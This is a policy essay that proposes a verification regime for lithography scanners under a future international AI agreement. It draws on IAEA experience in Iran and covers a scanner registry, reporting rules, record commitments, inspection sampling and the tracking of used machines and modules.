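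Ordinary safeguards on the uranium continued meanwhile. Inspectors visited the Fordow enrichment plant as late as 10 June 2025, and they knew of 125 full-sized cascades, containing more than 20,000 centrifuges, at three declared plants. So for more than four years, the IAEA knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed at those plants but not how many it had made. An agreement that covered only the scanners running in declared fabs would have the same gap.

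Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency then lost track of the enriched uranium too, including an estimated 440.9 kg at 60% U-235. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November.

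By early 2026 Iran had let inspectors into almost all of its undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the damaged ones. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, states that the agency cannot verify Iran's inventories of centrifuges and related equipment. The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports an inspection of the Bushehr power plant but no access to Iran's other declared facilities since the previous report. The agency could give no information on the number of centrifuges and attributed this to losing access to workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the first attack.

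The standoff continued into November. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

IAEA inspectors have visited only three of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about the fourth, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA's current rules require a state to submit design information as soon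 as it decides to build, but Iran stopped applying them in February 2021. An older version required the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A scanner agreement should copy the stricter rule, because a fab takes years to build and inspectors could use that time to learn the site before any scanner arrived.

Scanner inspectors could recover from a break in access more easily than the IAEA if the machines were imported. Iran built its own centrifuges, so no foreign supplier can say how many exist. But foreign vendors delivered China's roughly 340 immersion scanners, so inspectors who returned after several years could count the machines and compare the total with the vendors' lists. They would know how many machines were missing, but not where those machines were or what the scanners had printed in the meantime. Chinese-made scanners would present the same problem as Iran's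 centrifuges. If inspectors lost access to the scanner factories for a year, they might never again have a reliable total.

This kind of monitoring is cheap by chip industry standards. The IAEA put the cost of verifying the 2015 deal, together with Iran's broader inspection agreement, at €10.4 million a year, about a sixth of the price of one immersion scanner. Political resistance to giving inspectors access is a far greater obstacle, as Iran's case shows.

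### How few missing scanners would matter

The IAEA designs its inspections around the "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb. The quantity is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. According to Baker, critics argue that a capable state could build a bomb with an eighth to a half as much.

Scanners need a similar threshold, and no one has set one. The calculation below is only an illustration. It estimates how many AI chips one missing immersion scanner could support, starting with the number of wafers:

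wafers per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 × utilisation / exposures per wafer

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and utilisation is the share of that time the scanner spends printing. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gives a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the type of immersion machine that China mostly bought in 2024. It also counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, of which a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each on such a machine. Those layers alone would take 24 to 48 exposures, so 40 per wafer is a reasonable middle value. At 275 wafers an hour and 60% utilisation:

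275 × 8,760 × 0.6 / 40 ≈ 36,000 wafers per year

The conversion from wafers to AI chips assumes that each chip contains two large dies, the rectangles of silicon that a fab cuts from the wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies of 800 mm² each, but many will be faulty. AEI reports that as few as 20% may work in SMIC's more difficult 5 nm process, and the middle case here assumes 40%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
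|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Wafers per year | 12,000 | 36,000 | 77,000 |
| Share of dies that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI chips per year | 72,000 | 430,000 | 1.4 million |

The results vary by a factor of nearly 20, but even the lowest is large. Baker's example of a violation, described earlier, required between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. In the low case, one scanner could support 10,000 chips in about two months and 100,000 in about 17 months. In the middle case, it could support 100,000 in about three months.

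The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia's 2022 AI chip) outside monitored sites. If a chip from the secret fab has a quarter of an H100's performance, the fab would make the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s a year in the low case, or about 50 a day, so one day's output would exceed the limit.

The same draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, roughly 1,000 of them could complete a run of that size in a month. In the low case, one scanner could support production of the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in about three weeks.

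The threshold quantity should therefore be one immersion scanner. It should also be one EUV scanner, since AEI estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

One missing scanner would probably achieve less than the table suggests, because a scanner cannot make a chip by itself. The secret fab would also need machines to coat, develop, etch, clean and measure wafers, deposit films and implant atoms, as well as a supply of masks. The finished dies would then need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which AEI considers separate bottlenecks for China.

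Actual production supports this caution. AEI estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers, and the middle case gives 3.2 million a year. Yet Huawei reportedly shipped only 800,000 AI chips in 2025, most of them with dies made by TSMC. In the middle case, two scanners would have been enough to produce that many. Many of China's scanners print other kinds of chip, and something other than scanner time must be limiting its output of AI chips. The table is best read as an upper limit on what a missing scanner could add.

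A secret fab with only one immersion scanner would stop whenever the machine broke down, so a careful violator would probably want several. That does not justify a threshold above one machine, because the violator could take one from each of several fabs, and a system that tolerated the loss of one machine per site would miss them all. Scanners can be counted in whole numbers, so inspectors need no special precision to apply a threshold of one.

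The system also needs a deadline for detecting diversion. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly. For less sensitive material it allows three months or a year. A state that removed a working scanner would have to dismantle it, move it, reinstall it and run wafers through hundreds of processing steps. This would probably take at least several months, so a check every three months might be enough for scanners in operation. Machines in crates would need closer monitoring, since the state could skip the dismantling and might have a secret fab ready to receive them.

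### Declared and undeclared sites

IAEA inspections have a strong record at the sites that states declare. Baker finds that in about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the inspections, because states that wanted a bomb may have found it easier to build one at undeclared sites.

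Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors failed to notice. The agreements gave the IAEA little authority to look beyond declared sites. One common explanation is that negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants.

Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol after Iraq came close to making a bomb. States that accept this supplementary agreement must report more of their nuclear activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit reported sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples almost anywhere else in the country. Baker finds no known case of a state building a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while under a protocol, but describes the system as nearly untested in this respect. The main test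 came from Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, the same day it ended monitoring of its centrifuge workshops.

A scanner agreement should therefore include the right to visit undeclared sites from the beginning. The wipe sampling that worked in Iran would not help, because a sample from a wall cannot show that an AI chip fab once stood there. Inspectors would depend more on knowing where to look. The IAEA already relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies for this, and Baker considers them irreplaceable.

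The rules should also make refusing access a violation in itself. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state has diverted material, if the agency cannot verify that the material is still in peaceful use. In June 2025, before the attacks, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify this for Iran. Without such a rule, a state that had moved a scanner could keep the case open indefinitely by refusing inspectors entry to the fab.

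Some of the IAEA's methods for finding undeclared activity could start without a treaty. Krawec compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible counterparts for AI models and computing hardware, and discussed three in detail. Krawec's ratings measure how feasible each tool would be to set up, not how reliably it would detect cheating.

Krawec gives the highest rating to a database of public information. The IAEA's version gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent. A version for lithography scanners could collect fab announcements, equipment tenders, shipping records and job advertisements for lithography engineers. It would probably be more reliable for finding large new fabs than for finding a single hidden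 machine.

Krawec gives a low rating to the complete inventory list, the tool that a scanner registry would most resemble, because no international body has the power to demand such lists from AI developers. The same objection applies to chipmakers, although a fab's list of scanners would be far shorter than a data centre's list of hardware.

Voluntary reporting partly carries over. Under the IAEA's scheme, states can share trade data that their agreements do not require, monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Krawec's version for AI would have developers publish more about their models, but the IAEA's scheme may suit lithography scanners better. The Netherlands and Japan could report their toolmakers' exports to an international body before any treaty exists and without the buyers' permission. That body would have to keep the reports confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

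## A registry of every scanner

Inspectors would check everything else against the scanner registry, yet most treaty proposals leave it out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of AI chip locations, but only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider this gap urgent. They think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. That could change as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, and they say tracking equipment would then strengthen controls on fabs. But the longer a registry is delayed, the harder it will be to reconstruct the starting inventory, because more machines will have been moved or scrapped without a record.

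*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two proposals with equipment controls. It proposes a tiered list of equipment that starts with EUV systems, a global supply registry, tags to document each change of custody, and audits of suppliers. States would face penalties for undeclared transfers or inventories that don't match. The design that follows is one way to turn this outline into working rules for scanners, and no government has adopted it.

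### Which machines to register

Drafters could borrow a technical threshold from export law. The US rule of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes every EUV machine. It covers scanners with wavelengths of 193 nm or longer only if their resolution is 45 nm or finer and their overlay, the error in lining up one printed pattern with an earlier one, is 2.4 nm or less.

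The rule calculates resolution with the Rayleigh formula and a fixed k1 of 0.25. A 193 nm scanner therefore reaches 45 nm only if its numerical aperture (NA) is at least 0.25 × 193 / 45, or 1.07. No dry machine can have an NA that high, so the resolution test separates dry from immersion machines.

The calculated resolution depends heavily on the constant k1. An anonymous lithography engineer, writing as Lithos Graphien in *Litho World & Commerce*, says the US rule of October 2022 set k1 at 0.35. That gave an immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 a calculated resolution of 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm, so a limit of 45 nm did not cover any scanner in that class.

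Using the overlay test in a registry would be a mistake. Graphien expected ASML to respond to the 2023 rule by selling the same hardware with software that worsened its overlay, a change ASML could later reverse. Fabs can also improve overlay by running every pass of a layer on one scanner, taking more measurements, or stripping and reprinting faulty layers. Export officials might accept these weaknesses in the test because they want to allow some sales. A registry doesn't block sales, so it doesn't need a test that exempts capable machines.

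Graphien suggests that a limit on lens size would be simpler than a resolution formula. A treaty could require states to register every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and every 193 nm scanner whose optics can reach a numerical aperture above 1. The treaty should define this limit by what the hardware can do, since software can also restrict the aperture. A treaty that simply cited the US rule would change whenever Washington revised it, as it did in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

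Customs officers would find a list of models easier to use than a technical threshold. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* describes Dutch export licensing by model, saying that it has covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024 and already covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. But a list would miss new models and new manufacturers until someone updated it. The technical threshold should therefore be the binding rule, with the list of models as a guide. For dry scanners, a yearly total for each fab would probably be enough.

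### What an entry would contain

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, so the registry could track a few major modules instead of every part. Good candidates are the projection optics, the light source and the stages that hold the mask and wafer. These are expensive and hard to make, and a scanner cannot print without them.

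| Field | Content | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker's number for the whole machine | Matches the entry to the maker's records |
| Model | Name and technical type | Shows which rules apply |
| Configuration | Upgrades and major options | Explains differences from the delivered machine |
| Major modules | Serial numbers of optics, light source and stages | Exposes a shell whose working parts are elsewhere |
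| Site and bay | Fab address and position on the floor | Lets inspectors find the machine quickly |
| Owner | Legal owner, parent company and operator | Shows who must answer questions |
| Status | Under construction, in transit, being installed, operating, stored or scrapped | Allows the worldwide totals to balance |

The module numbers guard against an owner removing the optics and light source for use in a secret fab and leaving an empty frame with the correct serial plate. An inspector who checked only the plate would count the scanner as present. Repairs also replace modules, so the owner would have to report each swap and say what happened to the old part.

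The owner field needs to include the parent company because a company can buy through another firm, and naming only the direct buyer would hide that link. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes "substitute entities" that could receive US chipmaking equipment when restricted Chinese companies could not.

The registry would also help inspectors estimate how many chips a fab can produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on a fab's chip output. A fab that shipped more chips than its registered scanners could plausibly print would have to explain the excess.

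### Who reports, and when

Fab owners would report to their own government, which would check the entries and send them to the international inspectorate. Toolmakers would report separately through their home governments. Both would use the same serial numbers, but neither should see the other's report before filing its own, or they could agree on a common error.

Updates would be rare, because scanners seldom move. The deadlines in this table are only suggestions:

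| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment from the factory | Vendor and receiving state | Before departure |
| Installation | Vendor and owner | Within 14 days of the first test wafer |
| Upgrade or module swap | Owner, and the vendor if involved | Within 30 days |
| Move, including after a resale | Owner and both states | 60 days before dismantling |
| Storage | Owner | Before the machine leaves its bay |
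| Scrapping | Owner | 60 days before, with inspectors present |

Owners should give notice before they move a machine, because the inspectors' task is much harder once it is in crates. A 60-day notice period should not burden owners, since they plan such moves well ahead. For the journey, Baker lists video cameras for chipmaking machines, along with GPS devices and security for the vehicles.

Warehouses also need a rule that each scanner must stay for a minimum period between arriving and being shipped out. Without one, the operator could always tell inspectors that the machine they wanted had just left. Baker suggests this rule for sites that store AI chips, and it would work for scanners too.

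Supervised destruction is a better choice for old immersion scanners than storing them until they are obsolete, which Baker suggests as an alternative for old chips. An immersion scanner can stay useful for so long that an inspectorate might have to guard it for decades.

### Comparing two sets of records

The comparison between state declarations and vendor records would expose different problems depending on which side had the error:

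| What happened | Vendor's records | State's declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state hid a scanner it had bought | Present | Absent | Mismatch |
| A vendor concealed a sale but the buyer declared it | Absent | Present | Mismatch |
| An owner resold a scanner without telling the vendor | Old site | New site | Mismatch, probably innocent |
| An owner moved a scanner to a secret fab but still declared it | Present | Present | Match, and only a visit would reveal the move |
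| A state built a scanner and hid it | Absent | Absent | No entry to compare |

Vendor records are most useful for catching a state that leaves imported machines out of its declarations. State declarations should be more current, and they are the only source for machines that a vendor has lost track of, but they are also the records a violator would falsify.

Toolmakers clearly keep sales records by customer. The House committee was able to separate their sales to restricted Chinese entities from their other sales, and the figures for some companies run into March and April 2025.

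Most early mismatches would be clerical errors. A treaty should therefore give both sides a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to explain a mismatch before inspectors have the right to visit. Without a deadline, a state could keep delaying its explanation while it moved the machine.

### Committing to records before a treaty exists

Vendor records would be less convincing if a vendor could edit them after a dispute began. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, proposes a technique for TSMC's chip records that would prevent undetected edits without making the records public. The proposal does not cover scanners, but the technique extends to them easily.

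The technique uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. ASML would hash each scanner's record, combine the hashes in pairs, and hash each pair. It would repeat the pairing until a single hash remained, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree, and ASML would publish only the root.

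When inspectors later ask about one scanner, ASML gives them that scanner's record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and they recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, ASML has not changed the record since publication. The inspectors learn nothing about the other scanners. For a registry of 2,000 scanners, they need only 11 hashes, because 11 rounds of pairing reduce 2,000 hashes to one.

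This works only if ASML adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who saw a neighbouring hash could test the limited number of plausible combinations of model, fab and date until one matched.

Scanner records also change more than chip records. The maker burns a chip's identifier into fuses at the fab, and they cannot be reset, but a scanner may go through several upgrades and moves. ASML should therefore add a new record for each event and leave the old ones unchanged. It could publish a new root every month, even when nothing had happened, so that no one could infer sales from the timing.

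The main reason to start early is credibility. nacicankaya argues that a commitment is most believable when it is made before any particular dispute, and that without one, an insider could tamper with a company's database. The technique is mature. Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion of them since 2013.

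ASML had not committed to its records before a dispute arose over whether it shipped EUV equipment to China. Publishing a root now would stop ASML, or someone inside the company, from rewriting its older records later, but it could not show that those records were honest.

The main limitation is therefore that the original records could be false. For chips, nacicankaya considers this "a somewhat contrived threat model", since TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. It is more realistic for scanners, because export controls have for years given buyers a reason to hide purchases. Inspectors could compare the number of records with the unit sales that ASML reports to investors. They could also ask Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, to commit to its own delivery records, so that hiding a scanner would require false records at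 both companies.

### Why inspectors should count every machine

Paper records can agree with each other and still be wrong, so inspectors would have to check the scanners in person. Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors could start counting AI chips in data centres immediately if states gave them access, whereas checking the chips' location remotely requires better chip security. Counting scanners in person would need as little technology as counting chips.

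For large inventories, inspectors usually check a random sample. If they check n machines out of N, each missing machine has a chance of about 1 − n/N of falling outside the sample. The chance that all d missing machines do so is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the violation, gives the sample size:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Take N as 1,400, near the low end of the estimate for EUV and immersion scanners combined. For a 95% chance of detection, b is 0.05:

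| Missing scanners | Scanners to check | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 40 | 3% |
| 10 | about 360 | 26% |
| 5 | about 630 | 45% |
| 1 | 1,330 | 95% |

Although sampling saves a lot of work when many machines are missing, it saves almost none when only one is. A single immersion scanner is a sensible threshold quantity, so inspectors might as well check the remaining 70 machines to be certain.

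Inspectors could feasibly count every scanner every three months. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during physical inventories. Counting 1,400 scanners every three months would mean 5,600 checks a year, or 4% of that number. With 2,300 scanners, near the high end of the fleet estimate, it would be under 7%. Each check might take longer, because inspectors would have to put on cleanroom suits and avoid disrupting production, but many scanners are in the same buildings, so inspectors could check several per visit.

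Sampling is still useful for the module numbers, since reading them could require a fab to stop the machine and open its panels. Suppose a fab has 40 scanners, and inspectors count all of them but open five at random on each visit. Their chance of finding one hollowed-out machine would be 12.5% on a single visit, 41% over a year of quarterly visits, and 66% over two years. A full check of modules once a year, perhaps during scheduled maintenance, would catch most of the cases that sampling missed.

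### Scanners that no Western vendor has recorded

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026, probably the same engineer as Lithos Graphien) estimates that about 350 advanced ASML immersion scanners are operating in China. ASML's delivery records should cover all of them, but not the immersion scanners that China now makes itself.

In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* attributed the Chinese-made DUV machines to a state-backed company in Shanghai. A day later, a Reuters report by Potkin identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first ones.

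Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Corporate records show it was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and belongs to two state-owned shareholders.

Press reports differ even on whether the first five machines have been delivered. Potkin wrote on 28 July that deliveries were expected during the year, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported two days later that Aishengna had already delivered all five. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, recalls earlier claims about Chinese scanners that journalists misreported or that were retracted. Inspectors can use press reports to identify which companies to ask about, but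 these reports cannot replace a declaration.

Aishengna is not the only maker. Its staff include teams from Yuliangsheng, a startup that began testing a DUV prototype in 2025, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older toolmaker that still presents scanners of its own. In November SMEE claimed that domestic suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems, which are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Inspectors would need to know which of these systems are immersion machines.

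Forecasts of how fast the gap will grow differ widely. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to manufacture immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW. @lithos_graphein rejects predictions that China will have the restricted immersion models by 2030, arguing that Nikon already makes machines as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs. The first viable domestic scanner for 7 nm chips will arrive in 2038, according to James's headline.

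Much of this disagreement is about commercial success, which a secret fab would not need. A state that wanted forbidden chips might accept a slow, unreliable scanner that no company would choose. The registry should therefore include domestically built scanners, starting with the first, even if they never threaten ASML's business.

To declare them, China would have to identify every factory that assembles scanners and every machine already built, including prototypes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that one prototype is an EUV machine, still years from production. The treaty would also have to define when a collection of parts becomes a scanner, since a state could otherwise keep nearly complete machines off the list indefinitely. A workable rule might be to count a machine once workers fit the projection optics into a frame.

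Comparing the maker's records with the state's declaration, the usual check, would prove little for Aishengna because its owners are companies belonging to the same state. Inspectors would need to count scanners at the factory. The Iran deal offers a precedent. Baker notes that its methods for sites such as centrifuge factories and stores included counting items, numbering them and, in some cases, visiting daily. At a scanner factory, inspectors could attach their own numbers to each frame and set of optics, then follow the machine to its first fab.

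Delay would make this harder. If Aishengna meets its targets and then continues at 20 machines a year, it will have built 65 by the end of 2029. Inspectors who arrived in 2030 would have to reconstruct the history of all 65 from Chinese records. A Merkle commitment by Aishengna would help a little by preventing later changes to those records.

China could raise a similar objection about Western machines. ASML, Nikon and Canon are based in countries allied with the United States, so Chinese officials might doubt that these companies' records list every scanner in American fabs. The right to count at the factory should therefore apply to every toolmaker.

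### Secrecy and levels of access

Chipmakers would object to sharing their equipment lists, and governments might not want to reveal fabs that make military chips. But states have made more sensitive disclosures. Baker notes that nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These examples are less reassuring about commercial secrets than military ones, because disclosing the location of a weapon base doesn't give commercial competitors an advantage.

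Vendors also have secrets to protect. @lithos_graphein considers the data scanners generate to be among ASML's most valuable assets, partly because a Chinese toolmaker could use it to improve its own machines, and says that even the fabs running the scanners cannot see it. The registry doesn't need this data, so the configuration field should list upgrades by name and leave out settings and performance measurements.

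The remaining information could be divided by who needs it:

| Audience | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | Merkle roots and national totals by scanner type |
| Governments in the agreement | Locations of declared fabs |
| Inspectorate headquarters | Full entries except module numbers and bay positions |
| Inspectors on site | Module numbers and bay positions, which stay at the fab |

Keeping the most detailed records at the fab would limit the damage if someone hacked the inspectorate. But the fab could alter these records between inspections, so it should also commit to them with a Merkle root.

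Restricting access to the registry prevents governments from comparing its entries with their own intelligence. One remedy is to let a government ask the inspectorate whether any scanner is registered at a particular address and receive a yes or no. The inspectorate would have to limit the number of questions so that a government could not map a rival's industry one address at a time. An accused state could also clear itself by revealing a single record from its Merkle tree and inviting inspectors to look at that machine, without exposing the rest of its fleet.

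## Used machines, spare parts and resale

Scanners often still work when their first owner no longer needs them, and the registry could lose track of a machine at each resale. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on ASML's website, reports that about 95% of the lithography systems the company had sold over 30 years were still in use. More than 5,000 were working at the end of 2022, which suggests that the number of dry and i-line machines is near or above the top of the earlier estimate of 2,000 to 4,000.

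If 5% of the immersion scanners ASML has sold had left service, that would be 60 to 90 machines. With a threshold quantity of one machine, inspectors would need to know what happened to each of them.

### The size of the trade

ASML (2026) reported selling 38 used systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. It sold another 12 in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second. That makes 82 in two and a half years, or about 33 a year.

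Few of the systems ASML refurbishes and resells are likely to be immersion scanners. According to Powers, ASML refurbishes around 30 systems in a typical year, of which 20 to 25 belong to the PAS family, an older line that predates immersion. The rest would mostly be TWINSCANs, which include both dry and immersion models. If that mix still holds, ASML resells fewer than ten immersion scanners a year and possibly none.

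Nikon also sells fully refurbished scanners with a warranty and cheaper used ones with limited guarantees, and it accepts trade-ins, according to Nikon Precision's *Refurbished Equipment*. The most advanced scanner listed there is a dry 193 nm model with a numerical aperture of 0.92, but the list gives only examples, so Nikon may also resell immersion scanners. Canon doesn't make immersion scanners, so its used machines would fall outside the registry.

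The vendors' figures leave out sales by independent dealers, such as SurplusGLOBAL of South Korea, and sales at auction. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) used listings from Alibaba's auction site to report that older ASML equipment was still selling at Chinese auctions in October 2025, but it did not name the models. There is no good public figure for the whole trade, and none of this evidence shows an immersion scanner being sold.

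Immersion scanners will probably become more common on the used market, because the oldest are now about 20 years old. Chinese fabs' demand for them could also grow if new machines became unavailable. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would further restrict immersion sales to China and the servicing of machines already there, according to 凤凰网. Digital Today reported in June that a bill restricting DUV exports to China had passed a key congressional committee in April. In early 2021, Nikkei reported that Chinese buyers were pushing up prices for used chipmaking equipment in Japan, but that was during a global chip shortage, so it is weak evidence about prices now.

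### From one fab to the next

A used scanner leaves a trail of ordinary business records. The table shows what inspectors could expect to find at each step and how they might lose track of the machine.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decommissioning | Equipment list, removal report | Fab | The machine sits in a warehouse and drops off the list |
| Sale to the vendor | Purchase contract, serial number | Vendor | The vendor splits the machine into parts |
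| Sale to a dealer | Invoice, storage record | Dealer | Nobody tells the vendor |
| End of a lease, or repossession | Lease or loan contract | Leasing firm or bank | The legal owner has never seen the machine |
| Auction | Listing, bill of sale | Auction house | The listing omits the serial number, or the buyer is a front |
| Refurbishment | Work order, list of replaced parts | Vendor or independent workshop | Removed parts leave without a record |
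| Export | Licence, customs entry | Exporter and government | A sale within one country needs no customs entry |
| Reinstallation | Acceptance test | New owner and installer | An independent installer does not report to the vendor |

Records of a used machine's location are most reliable when the vendor handles every step of the transfer. Nikon removes, moves and reinstalls machines, and its engineers will also inspect and install a scanner bought from someone else. It warns buyers about the risks of machines that other companies have removed, stored or installed. Nikon has a commercial reason to say this, but the warning also indicates that owners can resell at least some scanners without the maker's help. After such a sale, the maker's records may still show the old site.

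When a machine is leased or repossessed, its owner can change while the machine stays where it is. The registry deadlines suggested earlier cover only moves, so owners should also have to report changes of ownership. Dealers, leasing firms and banks should have to register any scanner they hold, even if they intend to sell it within weeks.

### EUV machines

No public evidence shows that anyone has resold an EUV machine for use in another fab. Every machine that ASML had refurbished by late 2023 was a DUV model. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in May 2026 that every EUV machine the company had shipped was either still in use by customers or had come back to ASML in pieces (TechCrunch, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*). That would explain where the 26 retired machines went, but not what ASML did with their parts.

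EUV machines will probably be resold eventually, since Powers writes that ASML designed them for easy refurbishment. ASML should know about any resale, because moving the machines takes special handling that customers cannot do alone, according to an ASML document described in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML also points to the machine's weight of about 180 tonnes and its need for constant servicing.

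These are good arguments that nobody has secretly moved a complete machine, but they don't apply to parts. Part of the American accusation concerned equipment associated with EUV machines, and counting whole machines can't rule out that such equipment was moved.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from components of older machines. The prototype, completed in early 2025, filled nearly an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

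The builders were former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Huawei helped coordinate a wider network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Most of this account comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The two people said the project was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. Intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer. One of the two people and another source said the prototype also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

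International banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, according to Reuters's sources. Reuters did not trace any auctioned machine to the prototype, so the auctions are only one possible source of its parts.

The project also had about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera at each desk recorded how the worker took parts apart and put them back together, and those who succeeded earned a bonus. Reuters did not explain where the EUV components came from. ASML denies sending any to China, so if the account is right, they probably came from a supplier or from a machine dismantled elsewhere.

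Fouquet rejects the idea that China has reverse-engineered ASML's EUV technology. He told TechCrunch that this would require a machine, that China has none, and that the facts point to little or no progress. Tom's Hardware calls it impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts. But Reuters described a crude machine many times larger than ASML's, not a rebuilt ASML scanner. Fouquet said in the same interview that ASML could build its first EUV machine only because 80% of it already existed from earlier knowledge and products. If so, parts from older DUV machines could plausibly save a competitor some work.

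The prototype is still far from a production scanner. In October 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) described China as touting a breakthrough in EUV.

### Tracking lenses, stages and light sources

A registry of whole machines would probably not have covered the parts in Shenzhen. An owner could truthfully report a scanner as scrapped and then sell its components. Some of the machines the parts came from may also have been dry models, which the registry would not list individually.

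The module numbers in the registry would help, provided that inspectors also tracked modules outside scanners. With four modules per machine (the optics, the light source and two stages), a fleet of 1,400 to 2,300 EUV and immersion scanners would contain between 5,600 and 9,200 of them, plus spares. Each type would have its own balance:

modules made = installed + declared spares + in repair or transit + destroyed + unaccounted for

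The optics are the most useful module to track, because Zeiss's records would cover most of the world's supply. If Zeiss had built 50 more sets than inspectors could find in scanners, in storage or on lists of destroyed parts, the inspectors would know that 50 were missing, even if every registered scanner were in place. The optics are also hard to replace. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

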